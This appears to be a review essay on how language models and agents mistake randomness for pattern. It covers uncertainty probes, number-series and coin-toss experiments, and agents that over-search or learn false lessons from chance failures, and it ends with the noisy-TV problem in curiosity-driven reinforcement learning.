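### What a larger model cannot settle

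Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their aleatoric label is a catch-all for everything that neither model knows. If both models are unsure of the result of a coin toss and the birthplace of an obscure politician, both uncertainties count as aleatoric, although anyone could look up the birthplace. The probe therefore predicts only which uncertainties a larger model would resolve.

A large model that has memorised a passage will make the opposite error and be certain of words that are otherwise unpredictable, so the researchers chose new articles. They also tried using Wikidata, a database of facts, to create labels without a stand-in. They asked for a book's author, which has one right answer, or for a book by a given author, which may have many. They could not produce a varied enough set of questions, and the models did not respond as expected.

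The probes may also be partly detecting places in a sentence where a fact belongs. The tokens that only the large model was certain about were often dates, names and technical terms. Recognising such places is useful, but a question such as "Who will win next year's cup final?" has exactly one answer, which nobody can know yet.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) finds that existing measures of a model's uncertainty easily confuse one source of uncertainty with another, and work best when missing knowledge is the only source. If a question has several valid answers, the measures count this variety as uncertainty and make correct answers look too uncertain. If the question itself is ambiguous, models usually settle on one interpretation and almost never ask for clarification, so the measured uncertainty is too low.

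Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, estimated epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately at every token as five small models worked through maths and logic problems. Their epistemic estimate measures how much a token's probability would change if the model's weights changed slightly. One of their aleatoric estimates is the entropy of the next-token forecast. Together, changes in these estimates over the course of a solution predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC of up to 0.807, and the first 300 tokens were enough to reach 0.801.

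The aleatoric estimates alone scored up to 0.78, and the epistemic one slightly less. Every problem had a single right answer, so wrong answers reflected failures of knowledge or reasoning rather than chance. The "aleatoric" estimates predicted these failures well, which suggests that they capture much of the model's ignorance. Grünefeld and colleagues wanted to predict errors and did not test whether their estimates separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

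### Explaining random numbers

A model's internal information is of little use to a reader unless it affects the model's answer. Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) tested this with number series in *The Idola Tribus of AI*. The title uses Francis Bacon's term "idols of the tribe", which refers to errors common to all people, such as seeing more order in the world than there is.

The researchers showed five models the first five terms of each of 724 series and asked them to "explain the regularity" in one sentence. Some series followed a simple rule, some followed a rule except for one term that was off by one, and 100 consisted of random whole numbers from 1 to 99. OpenAI's o3 judged the explanations. On a random series, a model succeeded if it gave a rule that fitted the numbers or stated that they were random.

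Every model explained every arithmetic series correctly, but on random series the success rate averaged only 26.8%. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a prompt that allowed the model to answer that a series was random. The results for the random series were:

| Model | Success, original prompt | Answered "random", original prompt | Answered "random" when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
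| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 5% | 83% |
| o3 | 52% | 28% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 43% | 14% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 17% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 0% | 86% |
| Average | 26.8% | 12.8% | 75.8% |

The original prompt presupposes that there is a pattern to explain. When models were allowed to answer "random", most of the false patterns disappeared for every model except Gemini, so the other four could usually tell that no simple rule fitted. They had mainly failed to report this. When o3 acted as judge, it rejected 48 of its own 100 explanations of random series. This supports the same reading, because o3 could check a rule against five numbers but had still offered rules that failed.

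The new prompt may also have encouraged models to answer "random" when they should not. With the original prompt, no model gave that answer for a series with a single wrong term. When the new prompt allowed it, models gave it for 7% to 20% of such series on average, depending on the type of rule, and o4-mini gave it for 59% of one type. Ishikawa and colleagues count these answers as successes because no exact rule fits, but a series such as 8, 10, 10, 11, 12 is far from random. Success on fully regular series did not fall, so the models were not simply calling everything random.

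Five terms are also too few to rule out a pattern, because a polynomial of degree four can fit any five numbers. For the researchers' example of a random series, 2, 33, 9, 25, 51, the polynomial gives −68 as the next term, although every number in the series must lie between 1 and 99. An explanation that fits the numbers shown may therefore be worthless, and the quickest way to test this is to ask the model for the next term.

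### Illusory patterns

In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) adapted three psychological experiments and compared nine models with 100 people per task. In one task, participants read reports of good and bad behaviour in two animal communities and chose a teammate from one of them. The larger community had 18 good reports and 8 bad, and the smaller had 9 good and 4 bad, so the proportion of good reports was the same. An investment task used the same design with two companies. In the third task, participants rated how strongly two events were connected, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant "uncertain".

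| Response | People | Average of nine models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the smaller community | 46% | 15% | 12% |
| Chose the smaller company | 40% | 31% | 43% |
| Rated the connection between events | 4.34 | 5.37 | 6.24 |

Mai and colleagues treat 50% as the correct rate for the two choices. They interpret a lower rate as evidence of a false association between being mentioned often and being good. On this measure, the average model showed a stronger tendency toward illusory patterns than people did.

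But preferring the option with more reports may be reasonable caution. Someone who initially considered every rate of good behaviour equally likely should, after reading the reports, estimate the rate at (18 + 1)/(26 + 2), or 67.9%, for the larger community and (9 + 1)/(13 + 2), or 66.7%, for the smaller. The smaller sample gives less reason to move away from the initial estimate of 50%. The difference is tiny, but the task forces a choice, and anyone who always picks the better option would choose the larger community every time. A model that chose the smaller community 0% of the time could therefore be reasoning soundly, so the distance between that rate and 50% does not measure the strength of an illusion.

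Mai and colleagues ran a control in which the larger community had a lower proportion of good reports (16 good and 8 bad) than the smaller one (9 good and 4 bad). GPT-5.2 still chose the smaller community only 31% of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on the starting assumption. Under the same assumption as before, the smaller community is slightly better (66.7% against 65.4%), so the model's preference looks like a mistake. But someone a little more sceptical, whose initial view carries the weight of ten imaginary reports, half good and half bad, would rate the larger community slightly higher (61.8% against 60.9%).

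Testing models with a wider gap between the proportions would settle whether caution explains their choices. Caution could not explain it if they still preferred a community with 13 good reports out of 26 to one with 11 out of 13. Models can use proportions, since they generally chose the option with the higher proportion when the number of reports was equal or nearly equal.

The third task, which describes coincidences such as a surge in a co-worker's emails before a promotion decision, provides better evidence. A rating above 4 isn't necessarily wrong, because a connection is plausible and people's average was also above 4. Two altered versions of the stories give a more informative comparison. GPT-5.2's average rating was 2.55 when the order of events made a connection unlikely and 6.98 when records directly showed one. Its rating for the ambiguous version was 6.24, more than four fifths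 of the way from the lower figure to the higher one, so it rated a suggestive coincidence almost as highly as a documented connection. Qwen2.5-14B's rating was only about halfway, so the tendency varies between models.

Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their ratings, but the ratings remained 11% above the human average. Mai and colleagues also changed the internal activations of three open models. They identified the ten features that changed most when a prompt reminded the model to consider uncertainty, then shifted those features in the same direction without the reminder. This lowered ratings by 8% to 25%. The change is an improvement only if the adjusted models still recognise real connections, which the stories with direct evidence could test.

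### Judging coin tosses

A coin toss has no story or social meaning, so it gives a cleaner test. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, asked GPT-3.5 whether sequences of heads and tails came from a random process or a non-random algorithm. They score how random a sequence seems by comparing the two explanations:

randomness = log₂ P(sequence | random process) − log₂ P(sequence | non-random process)

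A fair coin produces any particular sequence of n tosses with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If the shortest program that generates the sequence is K bits long, the formula gives the non-random explanation a probability of 2⁻ᴷ, so the score is K − n. If "alternate heads and tails" takes about 10 bits to describe, six alternating tosses score 4, which favours chance, and twenty score −10, which favours the rule by about 1,000 to 1.

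GPT-3.5 was confident that short repeating sequences were random, but as the repetitions accumulated, it switched abruptly to being confident that they were not. An abrupt switch is reasonable because each further toss that fits the rule doubles the odds in favour of the rule. Bigelow and colleagues found the same behaviour for nine repeating patterns. These results measure how much repetition it takes before the model judges a sequence non-random, but not how often it misjudges real coin tosses that way.

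Models' attempts to imitate coin tosses suggest that they might see patterns too often. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) asked several models to flip 20 coins. More than 94% of the sequences began with heads, compared with about 80% of those that people make up. The models also switched between heads and tails too often and produced too few long runs, usually more so than people do.

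Twenty tosses of a fair coin include a run of at least four heads or four tails about 77% of the time. If a model produces fewer such runs when it imitates coin tosses, and it uses those imitations as its standard for randomness, it would misclassify many real runs as patterns. This is a conjecture, since a model can describe a distribution accurately and still be unable to sample from it, and recognising randomness may be separate from both abilities.

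### Research agents and pure noise

Newer models can write and run code, so they don't need to judge randomness by inspection. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four agents 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors, at most one of which had any real effect. An agent could conclude that its forecasting model would beat the historical average, that it would not, or that it had found no predictability.

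In 110 datasets of pure noise, Claude Opus 5.5 reported a winning model 34% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 16%, GPT-6.1 Terra 44% and the open model Qwen3-32B 35%. A conventional statistical test that corrects for the number of predictors gave a false alarm in 8% of them. The agents were allowed to report that nothing was predictable, so being forced to pick a model doesn't explain these errors.

Searching does explain many of the false discoveries. When several useless predictors are available, one will often look good by luck. Liu checked 80 of the noise datasets and found that 51% contained a predictor that would pass an ordinary test at the 5% level. The agents announced a discovery in 16% to 42% of these datasets, so they seem to have allowed for luck, but not enough.

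Liu then added one sentence to the instructions. It told the agents to report success only if they would reject the absence of predictability at the 5% level, taking into account everything they had tried. Here are the results for the three commercial agents, with new runs without the rule for Sol and Terra:

| Agent | False alarms, no rule | False alarms, 5% rule | Real signals found, no rule | Real signals found, 5% rule |
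|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

The rule almost eliminated false alarms, but Sol and Terra became so cautious that they missed most real signals. A conventional test with a false-alarm rate of 1% would have found about 25% of the real signals. Opus did about as well as an equally strict conventional test. Without the rule, none of the three was clearly better than an equally lenient test at telling signal from noise. Their weakness is therefore mostly in deciding how much evidence to require.

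A single sentence of context can sway whether Opus reports success. In a related experiment, Liu told it either that earlier research indicated a real signal or that a real signal was very unlikely. Opus reported success in 61% of datasets after the encouraging sentence and 32% after the discouraging one, although the data were identical.

Testing on new data protects against false findings better than instructions do. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), eleven language models analysed simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. When they could try ten rounds of analyses on the complete data, they found a significant effect in 9.6–12.5% of experiments, instead of the expected 5%. When they had to choose each analysis before seeing the next batch of data, the rate fell to 5.4–7.9%. The analyses they proposed in that setting were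 no better, since picking the most significant of them on the complete data brought the rate back up to 8.8–12.1%.

Real datasets don't come with a known answer, but shuffling them can create versions that do. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, gave GPT-5.2-Codex 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and copies with every column shuffled separately, which keeps each column's values but destroys the relationships between columns. The agent answered each version 100 times on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes), with small changes that should not affect the conclusion.

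For five datasets, the agent clearly favoured "yes" on the real data and gave different answers on the shuffled copies. For another five, it leaned towards "no". For the remaining dataset, on schools, its average answer was 55.8, a slight "yes", but its answers overlapped too much with those it gave on the shuffled copies for the researchers to trust the conclusion. Rewolinski and colleagues also found that the agent's stated confidence poorly predicted whether its conclusion would hold across runs.

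### A test protocol

A fair test needs random and patterned items that are otherwise alike. One suitable pair is a fair coin and a device that repeats its previous result 80% of the time. Both produce heads half the time, so counting heads doesn't distinguish them. Forty tosses provide enough evidence, because an ideal observer who knew both possibilities would confuse them only about 2% of the time. The tester should generate new sequences for every run and keep random ones that contain long streaks, because removing them would make the remaining random sequences alternate too much.

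The prompt should offer "random", "patterned" and "not enough evidence" as equally acceptable answers, and vary their order. The tester should report both the share of random items that a model calls patterned and the share of patterned items that it calls random. With only the first figure, a model that calls everything random would appear to make no mistakes. Repeating the test with wording that hints at a pattern, and again with wording that hints at chance, would show how much the wording affects the answers.

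The model should then forecast the next 50 tosses, seeing each result before it forecasts the next. This makes it much harder to succeed with a rule that merely fits the past. The average logarithmic penalties, in bits per toss, would be:

| Forecast | Fair coin | Device that repeats 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% chance of a repeat | 1.32 | 0.72 |

Seeing a pattern in the fair coin adds an average of 0.32 bits per toss to the forecasting loss, and missing the device's pattern adds 0.28. Comparing the forecasts with the verbal answers would also help show where a model fails. If a model calls the device random but forecasts repeats at close to 80%, it has picked up the pattern and failed to report it. If it calls the fair coin random but keeps forecasting that a streak will end, its verbal answer is right but its forecasts don't reflect it.

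These items test whether a model can find structure in the data it has, but not whether it can recognise what other data might reveal. To test that, the tester can ask the model which of two coins is worth observing, a fair one or one that favours an unknown side 99 to 1. The tester can then check that a single toss changes the model's forecast only for the biased coin.

Models that can run code may do much better on all of these items, so the tester should run the protocol both with and without tools. With 100 items of each kind, the margin of error on a rate near 50% is about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect failures as large as those in the number-series experiment.

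## Whether agents stop searching and discount luck

An agent that recognises a coin as fair should stop paying to watch it and should not change its plans after one unlucky toss. Agents can fail at either for reasons unrelated to how they judge randomness. An agent may overspend on information because it mistakes noise for a pattern, but it may also judge the noise correctly and then ignore the price or fail to act on that judgement.

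### What an observation is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision's outcome from making an observation first, before subtracting its cost. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, calculate it for an agent that can ask a question before acting:

value of information = expected payoff of the best action after the answer − expected payoff of the best action now

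The agent should ask only if this value exceeds the price of asking.

Suppose a correct call of a coin pays 10, a wrong call pays nothing, and seeing one earlier flip costs 1. The agent knows that the coin lands on one side 90% of the time, but not which side. Without a flip, it has a 50% chance of being right and expects to win 5. If it sees a flip land heads, it becomes 90% sure that the coin favours heads, and the chance of heads on the next flip is

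0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Calling heads then wins 8.2 on average. The flip is worth 3.2, so buying it for 1 gains 2.2. If the coin is fair, the flip is worth nothing, so buying it loses 1.

A second flip of the biased coin doesn't by itself improve the agent's call. If it matches the first, the agent makes the same call as before, and if it doesn't, the odds are even again and the original call is as good as the other. The second flip still gives about 0.21 bits of information about which way the coin is biased, so an agent that valued only information gain would choose to flip again.

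If flips are cheap, the second one may still be worth buying because it could make a third flip valuable. There is an 18% chance that the second flip won't match the first, and a third would then be worth 3.2. If each flip costs 0.1, this possibility is worth about 0.56 after subtracting the third flip's price, so the agent should continue. If each flip costs 1, it is worth about 0.40, so the agent should stop after one flip. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026), which examines when agents should stop calling tools, likewise shows that continuing can be worthwhile if several further steps together are worth their cost, even when the next step alone is not.

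### When the agent leaves out chance

Now suppose the coin is fair, but the agent considers only the two biased coins. It buys the flip and expects to be right 82% of the time, but is right 50% of the time. If it sees a second flip, the two flips will match half the time, and when they do, the agent will be 0.81/0.82, or about 99%, sure of a bias that does not exist.

More data makes this worse. The agent's odds in favor of the leading side grow ninefold for each flip that side is ahead. After 100 flips of a fair coin, one side typically leads by about eight, which gives odds of 43 million to 1. The agent cannot conclude that the coin is fair because its hypotheses don't include that possibility.

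An agent that allows for the possibility that the coin is fair behaves very differently. If it gives that possibility a probability f, the first flip is worth 3.2 × (1 − f), so it should pay 1 for the flip only if f is below about 69%. If it starts with even odds that the coin is fair, it should still be 38% sure of that after two matching flips. A hundred flips would practically settle the question, because a fair coin would give roughly 50 heads and a biased one roughly 90 or 10.

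A common stopping rule is to keep asking until confidence passes a threshold, such as 80%. This works when the available answers can settle the question, but an agent that correctly stays at 50% on a fair coin would never reach the threshold and would keep requesting flips forever. Dong and colleagues compared such thresholds with a model that estimates the value of each possible question. The model matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each task and price per question.

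The method did less well when the penalty for asking questions was high. In a guessing game with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while a model that never asked anything scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates would not ask questions that lower its score on average, so this one probably overestimated how much the answers would tell it. The formula uses the model's own probabilities, so an agent that wrongly believes a fair coin is biased will calculate a high value for a worthless flip.

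### Tests that cannot change the decision

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) measures how often models buy information that is not worth its price. In each of its 324 scenarios, a model works with an unreliable partner and decides whether to rely on the partner, check the work or help. The model knows all the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step.

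In 32 of the scenarios, the model could buy a test that was not worth its price. The seven models bought 108 of a possible 224 such tests. Of the 108, 61 would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have changed the best next decision, as with the second flip of the biased coin. Claude Sonnet 5 bought the test in 29 of the 32 scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. But GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at every step in 314 of the 324 scenarios, so over-testing is not a general limit of language models.

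Wrong beliefs about the partner explain only part of this. In 36 pairs of scenarios with different evidence, Claude Sonnet 5 always changed or kept its decision as it should have, but it chose the best action in both scenarios in only 86% of pairs. In one pair, it bought more protection than it needed after the partner succeeded, and more still after the partner failed. For 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence, which corrected some errors and introduced others.

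Looking can also leave an agent worse off, even when it is free. Someone deciding alone normally can't lose by receiving free information, because they can ignore it. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) presents an exception, a game in which an agent may read records and then travel back in time to change an event, but can't change anything it has read. In one story, a dance needs a dragon head that someone probably forgot to load onto a van. If the agent goes straight back, it can make sure the head is loaded. If it first looks at a photo taken after the van left, there is a 70% chance that the photo shows the head left behind, in which case the agent can no longer load it.

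Claude Sonnet 5.5 read such harmful records in 56% of games and succeeded in 67%, compared with 91% for the best strategy. It could apply the rule, since after reading the wrong record it usually gave up the change or wrote that the attempt would fail. But like several other models in the test, it seldom worked out the consequences of reading a record before reading it. A general reminder in the rules that reading can make changes impossible roughly halved these mistakes. Attaching the same reminder to every record cut them to 1%, and the model still read the records it needed. DeepSeek Flash read harmful records in only 4% of games without any reminder.

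### Right judgement, wrong action

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a search tool stops working. Each question required two facts and came with ten paragraphs, two of which contained those facts. The agent could take up to eight actions, each of which was a search of the paragraphs, a keyword lookup or its final answer.

The researchers made the tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from other questions. In some runs it failed throughout. In others it recovered after one to three failures, failed from the third result onwards, or worked normally, so an agent could not do well by always giving up or always persisting. After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy whether the result was useful. This kept the question from influencing what the agent did next.

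The models called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. All but one of the models in this check also recognised a relevant paragraph 77–98% of the time when it first appeared, so they were not just calling everything useless. But after judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 1 of 284 questions and almost always searched until it ran out of actions. When the researchers made it answer after the fifth useless result, it was right on 114 of the 284.

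The agents here took the wrong action even though they did not mistake irrelevant text for evidence and many could have answered from memory.

The agents might still have expected the next search to work, so the researchers asked three smaller models to estimate their chance of success if they kept searching and if they answered immediately. One overestimated the value of continuing, but the other two did not. Even when its own estimates favoured answering, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 32 times out of 595.

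The original instructions also gave agents some excuse, because they mentioned neither the limit on actions nor that an unanswered question counted as wrong. Zhang and colleagues tried several additions to the prompt and measured whether agents then stopped because of the evidence. For decisions at the same step, they calculated

contrast = chance of answering if every result so far looked useless − chance of answering if the latest looked useless but an earlier one looked useful

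A positive contrast means that an unbroken run of useless results makes the agent more likely to stop. An agent that stops at a fixed time has a contrast of zero, and one that tends to answer after finding something useful has a negative contrast.

| Addition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | 0.01 |
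| Permission and the limit on actions | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Permission, the limit and a price per search | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| Permission and a rule to answer after five useless results | −0.31 | 0.09 | −0.18 | 0.08 |
| The same rule, enforced by software | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Telling the three smaller models their action limit made them answer, but mostly with their last action. When the researchers raised the limit from 8 actions to 16, these models typically answered at the sixteenth action and made about twice as many searches with no more success. Stating the stopping rule worked partly for two models and not at all for the others. Showing the three smaller models a running count of useless results at every step did not make them stop because of the evidence either.

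The enforced rule removed every option except answering after five judgements of "useless" in a row, so it produced positive contrasts by design. The gain in success is more informative. Across all the tool conditions, average success rose by 3 to 10 percentage points for the four models in the table and Claude Haiku 4.5. The rule used only the agents' own judgements, so those judgements contained enough information for a better decision.

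An agent can score higher without stopping for the right reason. Telling Qwen2.5-7B the limit on actions raised its average success more than the enforced rule did, even though the model still stopped at the deadline. When allowed to reason at length, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions if the tool failed throughout. But it also gave up before seeing any real result on 47% of questions when the tool recovered after two failures.

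Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that, unaided, based its decisions to stop partly on the evidence. It still ran out of actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule had triggered. These agents are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so newer ones may do better. The best threshold also depends on the tool. When the search tool recovered only after a fifth failure, the rule ended the search too soon and made both Qwen3 models less successful.

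### Teaching agents when to stop

In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to recognise when a conversation contains enough information for a medical diagnosis. They simulated conversations between doctors and patients and had a separate model attempt a diagnosis after each answer. They looked for a single answer that raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points.

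For each such conversation, they made a second version with a less useful final question and answer, which left the chance of a correct diagnosis below 30%. They labelled the original "stop" and the altered version "continue", and added a written explanation of each decision. The two versions differed only in the last exchange, so the model could not learn to predict the label from the conversation's length.

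Ordinary fine-tuning, without these pairs, did teach that shortcut. The model became more likely to stop as a conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had said. The model trained on the pairs stopped at more useful moments and led to more correct diagnoses than a rule that stopped after the same average number of questions. Its advantage over the rule was smaller on skin conditions, which the training had not focused on, but the ordinary fine-tuned model did worse than the rule there. The same method improved accuracy on competition mathematics and shortened the reasoning.

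The training teaches a model to notice that it knows enough, which is different from noticing that nothing more can be learned. Liu and colleagues also tried a reinforcement learning version that rewarded the model for continuing whenever its chance of success was below 50%. This reward would teach the model to keep asking even when no question could raise that chance. To cover such cases, the training data would need conversations in which the right decision is to stop while still unsure.

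Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, trained a model by trial and error in simulated business tasks, scoring each attempt against the solution of an underlying mathematical problem. One of their test tasks lets an agent pay to inspect options before choosing one. Inspecting another option is worthwhile on its own if

expected amount by which it beats the best option so far > price of inspecting it

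In one example, the untrained model found the option it eventually chose, worth 93.29, after two cheap inspections. It then inspected all 14 options "to ensure I'm not missing a better option", paid 134 in total and lost 40.71 overall. The trained model stopped after eight inspections costing 27 in total, chose the same option and kept 66.29. If another option's value were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, inspecting it would raise the best value found above 93.29 by only about 0.23 on average, while the average inspection cost almost 10.

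These two runs illustrate better stopping but don't show how often training produces it. Across 100 tasks of this kind, the average score rose only from 0.31 to 0.38, where 1 is the best result possible with hindsight. The training tasks were about stock control, delivery routes and bargaining, and scores on five types of planning task rose much more, from 0.20 to 0.82. Learning to plan well evidently did little to teach the model when to stop inspecting.

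### Lessons drawn from luck

An agent can also misread chance in its own history. Many agents write down lessons after a task and read them before the next one, so they can record a run of bad luck as a lesson and keep following it. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested this in 256 simulated office tasks, each with two tools that did the same job at the same cost. A log showed how reliable each tool was. In one example, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145.

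In the scripted previous run, the better tool failed because of a temporary error. The failure should hardly matter, since it lowers that tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, while the other tool's is 60.4%. A model then wrote a lesson about the run, following instructions adapted from ReasoningBank, a published memory system for agents. A new session of the same model read the log, the result of the previous run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

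Averaged over eleven models, the new session chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases. When an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, with the same log and the same reported failure, the rate was only 0.4%. The lesson had its effect only when the previous run was reported as a failure. When the same lesson came with a report that the run had succeeded, the rate was 0.2%.

In half the tasks, the log also included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events. The lesson raised the rate of worse choices by 4.2 percentage points in those tasks and by 18.1 in the others, after subtracting any effect it had following a success. Only the smaller figure clearly measures a mistake about chance, because without the statement a recent failure could mean that the tool is currently broken, and switching may be reasonable caution. The two figures also come from different sets of tasks, so they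 do not prove that the statement caused the whole difference.

Good luck had almost no effect. When the worse tool had happened to succeed, models chose it in 0.4% of cases with the resulting lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. One possible reason is that ReasoningBank uses separate instructions for success and failure, and the failure instructions have the model work out why the run failed and how to prevent it. These instructions presuppose that there is something to explain, as did the request to "explain the regularity" of random numbers in the experiment by Ishikawa and colleagues. In several examples, the lesson was to switch tools after an error during a run, and the model applied it at the start of the next run.

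Nakayashiki tried two remedies. One added three sentences asking the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, and pointing out that a single outcome does not prove it right or wrong. The other used the same instructions after success and failure and allowed the writer to state that nothing needed to change. Here is how often models chose the worse tool after a chance failure:

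| Model | Original lesson | Lesson judging the decision | Lesson from shared instructions | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
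| Average of all eleven | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The other five models were much less affected. With the original lesson, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna did so only occasionally. One of Opus's lessons described the failure as "expected variance".

Neither remedy worked for every model. The experiment included only temporary failures, so it can't show whether the remedies would make an agent slower to abandon a permanently broken tool. Each model read only one lesson, so it is unknown whether the effects of several lessons would add up. An agent that saves a lesson after every failure would soon collect several, since a tool that works 84% of the time fails about once in six runs.

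### Finding the cause of over-searching

An agent that buys too much information may have misread chance, but it may also be following a habit or a badly worded prompt, or ignoring the cost. Its spending alone cannot distinguish these causes. A tester should first ask how likely the agent thinks it is to call the coin correctly now, and how likely it would be after seeing another flip. With a prize of 10, the agent's own answers imply that the flip is worth

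10 × (expected accuracy after the flip − accuracy now)

If an agent thinks that seeing a flip of a fair coin would raise its accuracy from 50% to 70%, it values the flip at 2, so paying 1 for it is sensible given that false belief. If it expects its accuracy to stay at 50% and pays anyway, it is paying for some reason other than misreading chance. An agent that expects 55% has misread chance slightly, but it values the flip at only 0.5, so something else must also be leading it to pay 1.

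The tester can then change one thing at a time. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses this approach to separate errors of belief from errors of decision. Its researchers first ask a model for its probabilities, then vary the payoffs and the wording while keeping the evidence the same. For the fair coin, the likely patterns are:

| Main cause | Agent's expected accuracy after another flip | Change most likely to stop the buying |
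|---|---|---|
| Misread chance | Above 50% | Stating that the coin is fair and its flips independent |
| Missing cost | 50% | Stating the price next to each offer of a flip |
| Prompt | 50% | Removing requests to investigate or find a pattern |
| Habit | 50% | A limit that software enforces |

The tester can also change the limit on purchases. If an agent buys 8 flips when allowed 8 and 16 when allowed 16, it is responding to the limit rather than to what it has seen. Before calling this habit, the tester should rule out a reward for surprise during training and a belief that buying flips influences the coin, since either could produce the same pattern.

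By these standards, the failing-search experiment mostly shows habit, since the agents judged the results correctly but kept searching despite the stated prices and rules. The unnecessary inspections and Zhang's time-travel game look more like cases where agents overlooked what they would lose by looking. In the lessons experiment, models did misread chance, at least when the log included a statement that failures were independent, but this led them to choose a worse tool rather than search longer. None of these experiments isolates an agent that keeps gathering data because it has mistaken pure chance for a pattern.

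The coin task could do so. In half the runs, the tester would tell the agent whether the coin is fair or favours an unknown side 90% of the time. In the other half, the agent would have to work this out from pairs of flips of other coins from the same box, which match 50% of the time if the coins are fair and 82% if they are biased. An agent that overspends on fair coins only when it has to work out the type is probably misreading chance, while one that also overspends after being told has another problem. Including both types of coin keeps an agent that never buys anything from looking wise:

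| Strategy | Average winnings, fair coin | Average winnings, biased coin |
|---|---|---|
| Never buy a flip | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Always buy one flip | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| Buy one flip only for the biased coin | 5.0 | 7.2 |

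## Rewarding exploration without rewarding noise

Training can teach an agent to watch noise even if the agent knows that it is noise. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, which in many tasks are too rare to learn from. An agent that earns a point only for leaving a maze may never earn one. Researchers therefore often add an intrinsic reward, which pays the agent for exploring:

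total reward = reward from the task + β × intrinsic reward

Here β sets the weight on exploration. A common approach is to reward prediction error. The agent forecasts what it will see next and receives a larger reward the worse its forecast is. This draws it to unfamiliar places, but also to anything random.

### The television and the unexplored room

Suppose a television switches at every step to one of 16 channels, chosen at random. The best possible forecast gives each channel a probability of 1/16, so each new picture brings log₂ 16 = 4 bits of surprise, however long the agent has been watching. An unexplored room whose walls are equally likely to be either of two colours yields 1 bit of surprise on the first visit and none after that.

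If the room is ten steps away along a familiar corridor, the agent gives up 80 bits of surprise on a round trip to gain 1. An agent that maximises surprise should never leave the television. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. The fault is in the reward, which increases with surprise whether or not the agent learns anything. The problem can occur even if the agent's forecasts are perfect and it has no false beliefs about the channels.

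In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, most of them video games, with prediction error as their only reward. The agents scored better than random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how they processed the images. The researchers saw no sign of the noisy-TV problem in the games, so they built a test for it.

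Burda and colleagues tested agents in a maze of nine rooms with a single reward for reaching the goal. Agents trained on that reward alone never reached the goal, while agents that also earned a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with long enough training.

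Burda and colleagues also point out that this can happen without any randomness in the environment. Predictable events can be unpredictable to the agent if its learning algorithm is poor, its model is too simple or it sees only part of the environment. For example, the cellular automaton rule 30 is deterministic, but it would have the same effect as the television on an agent whose network cannot learn it.

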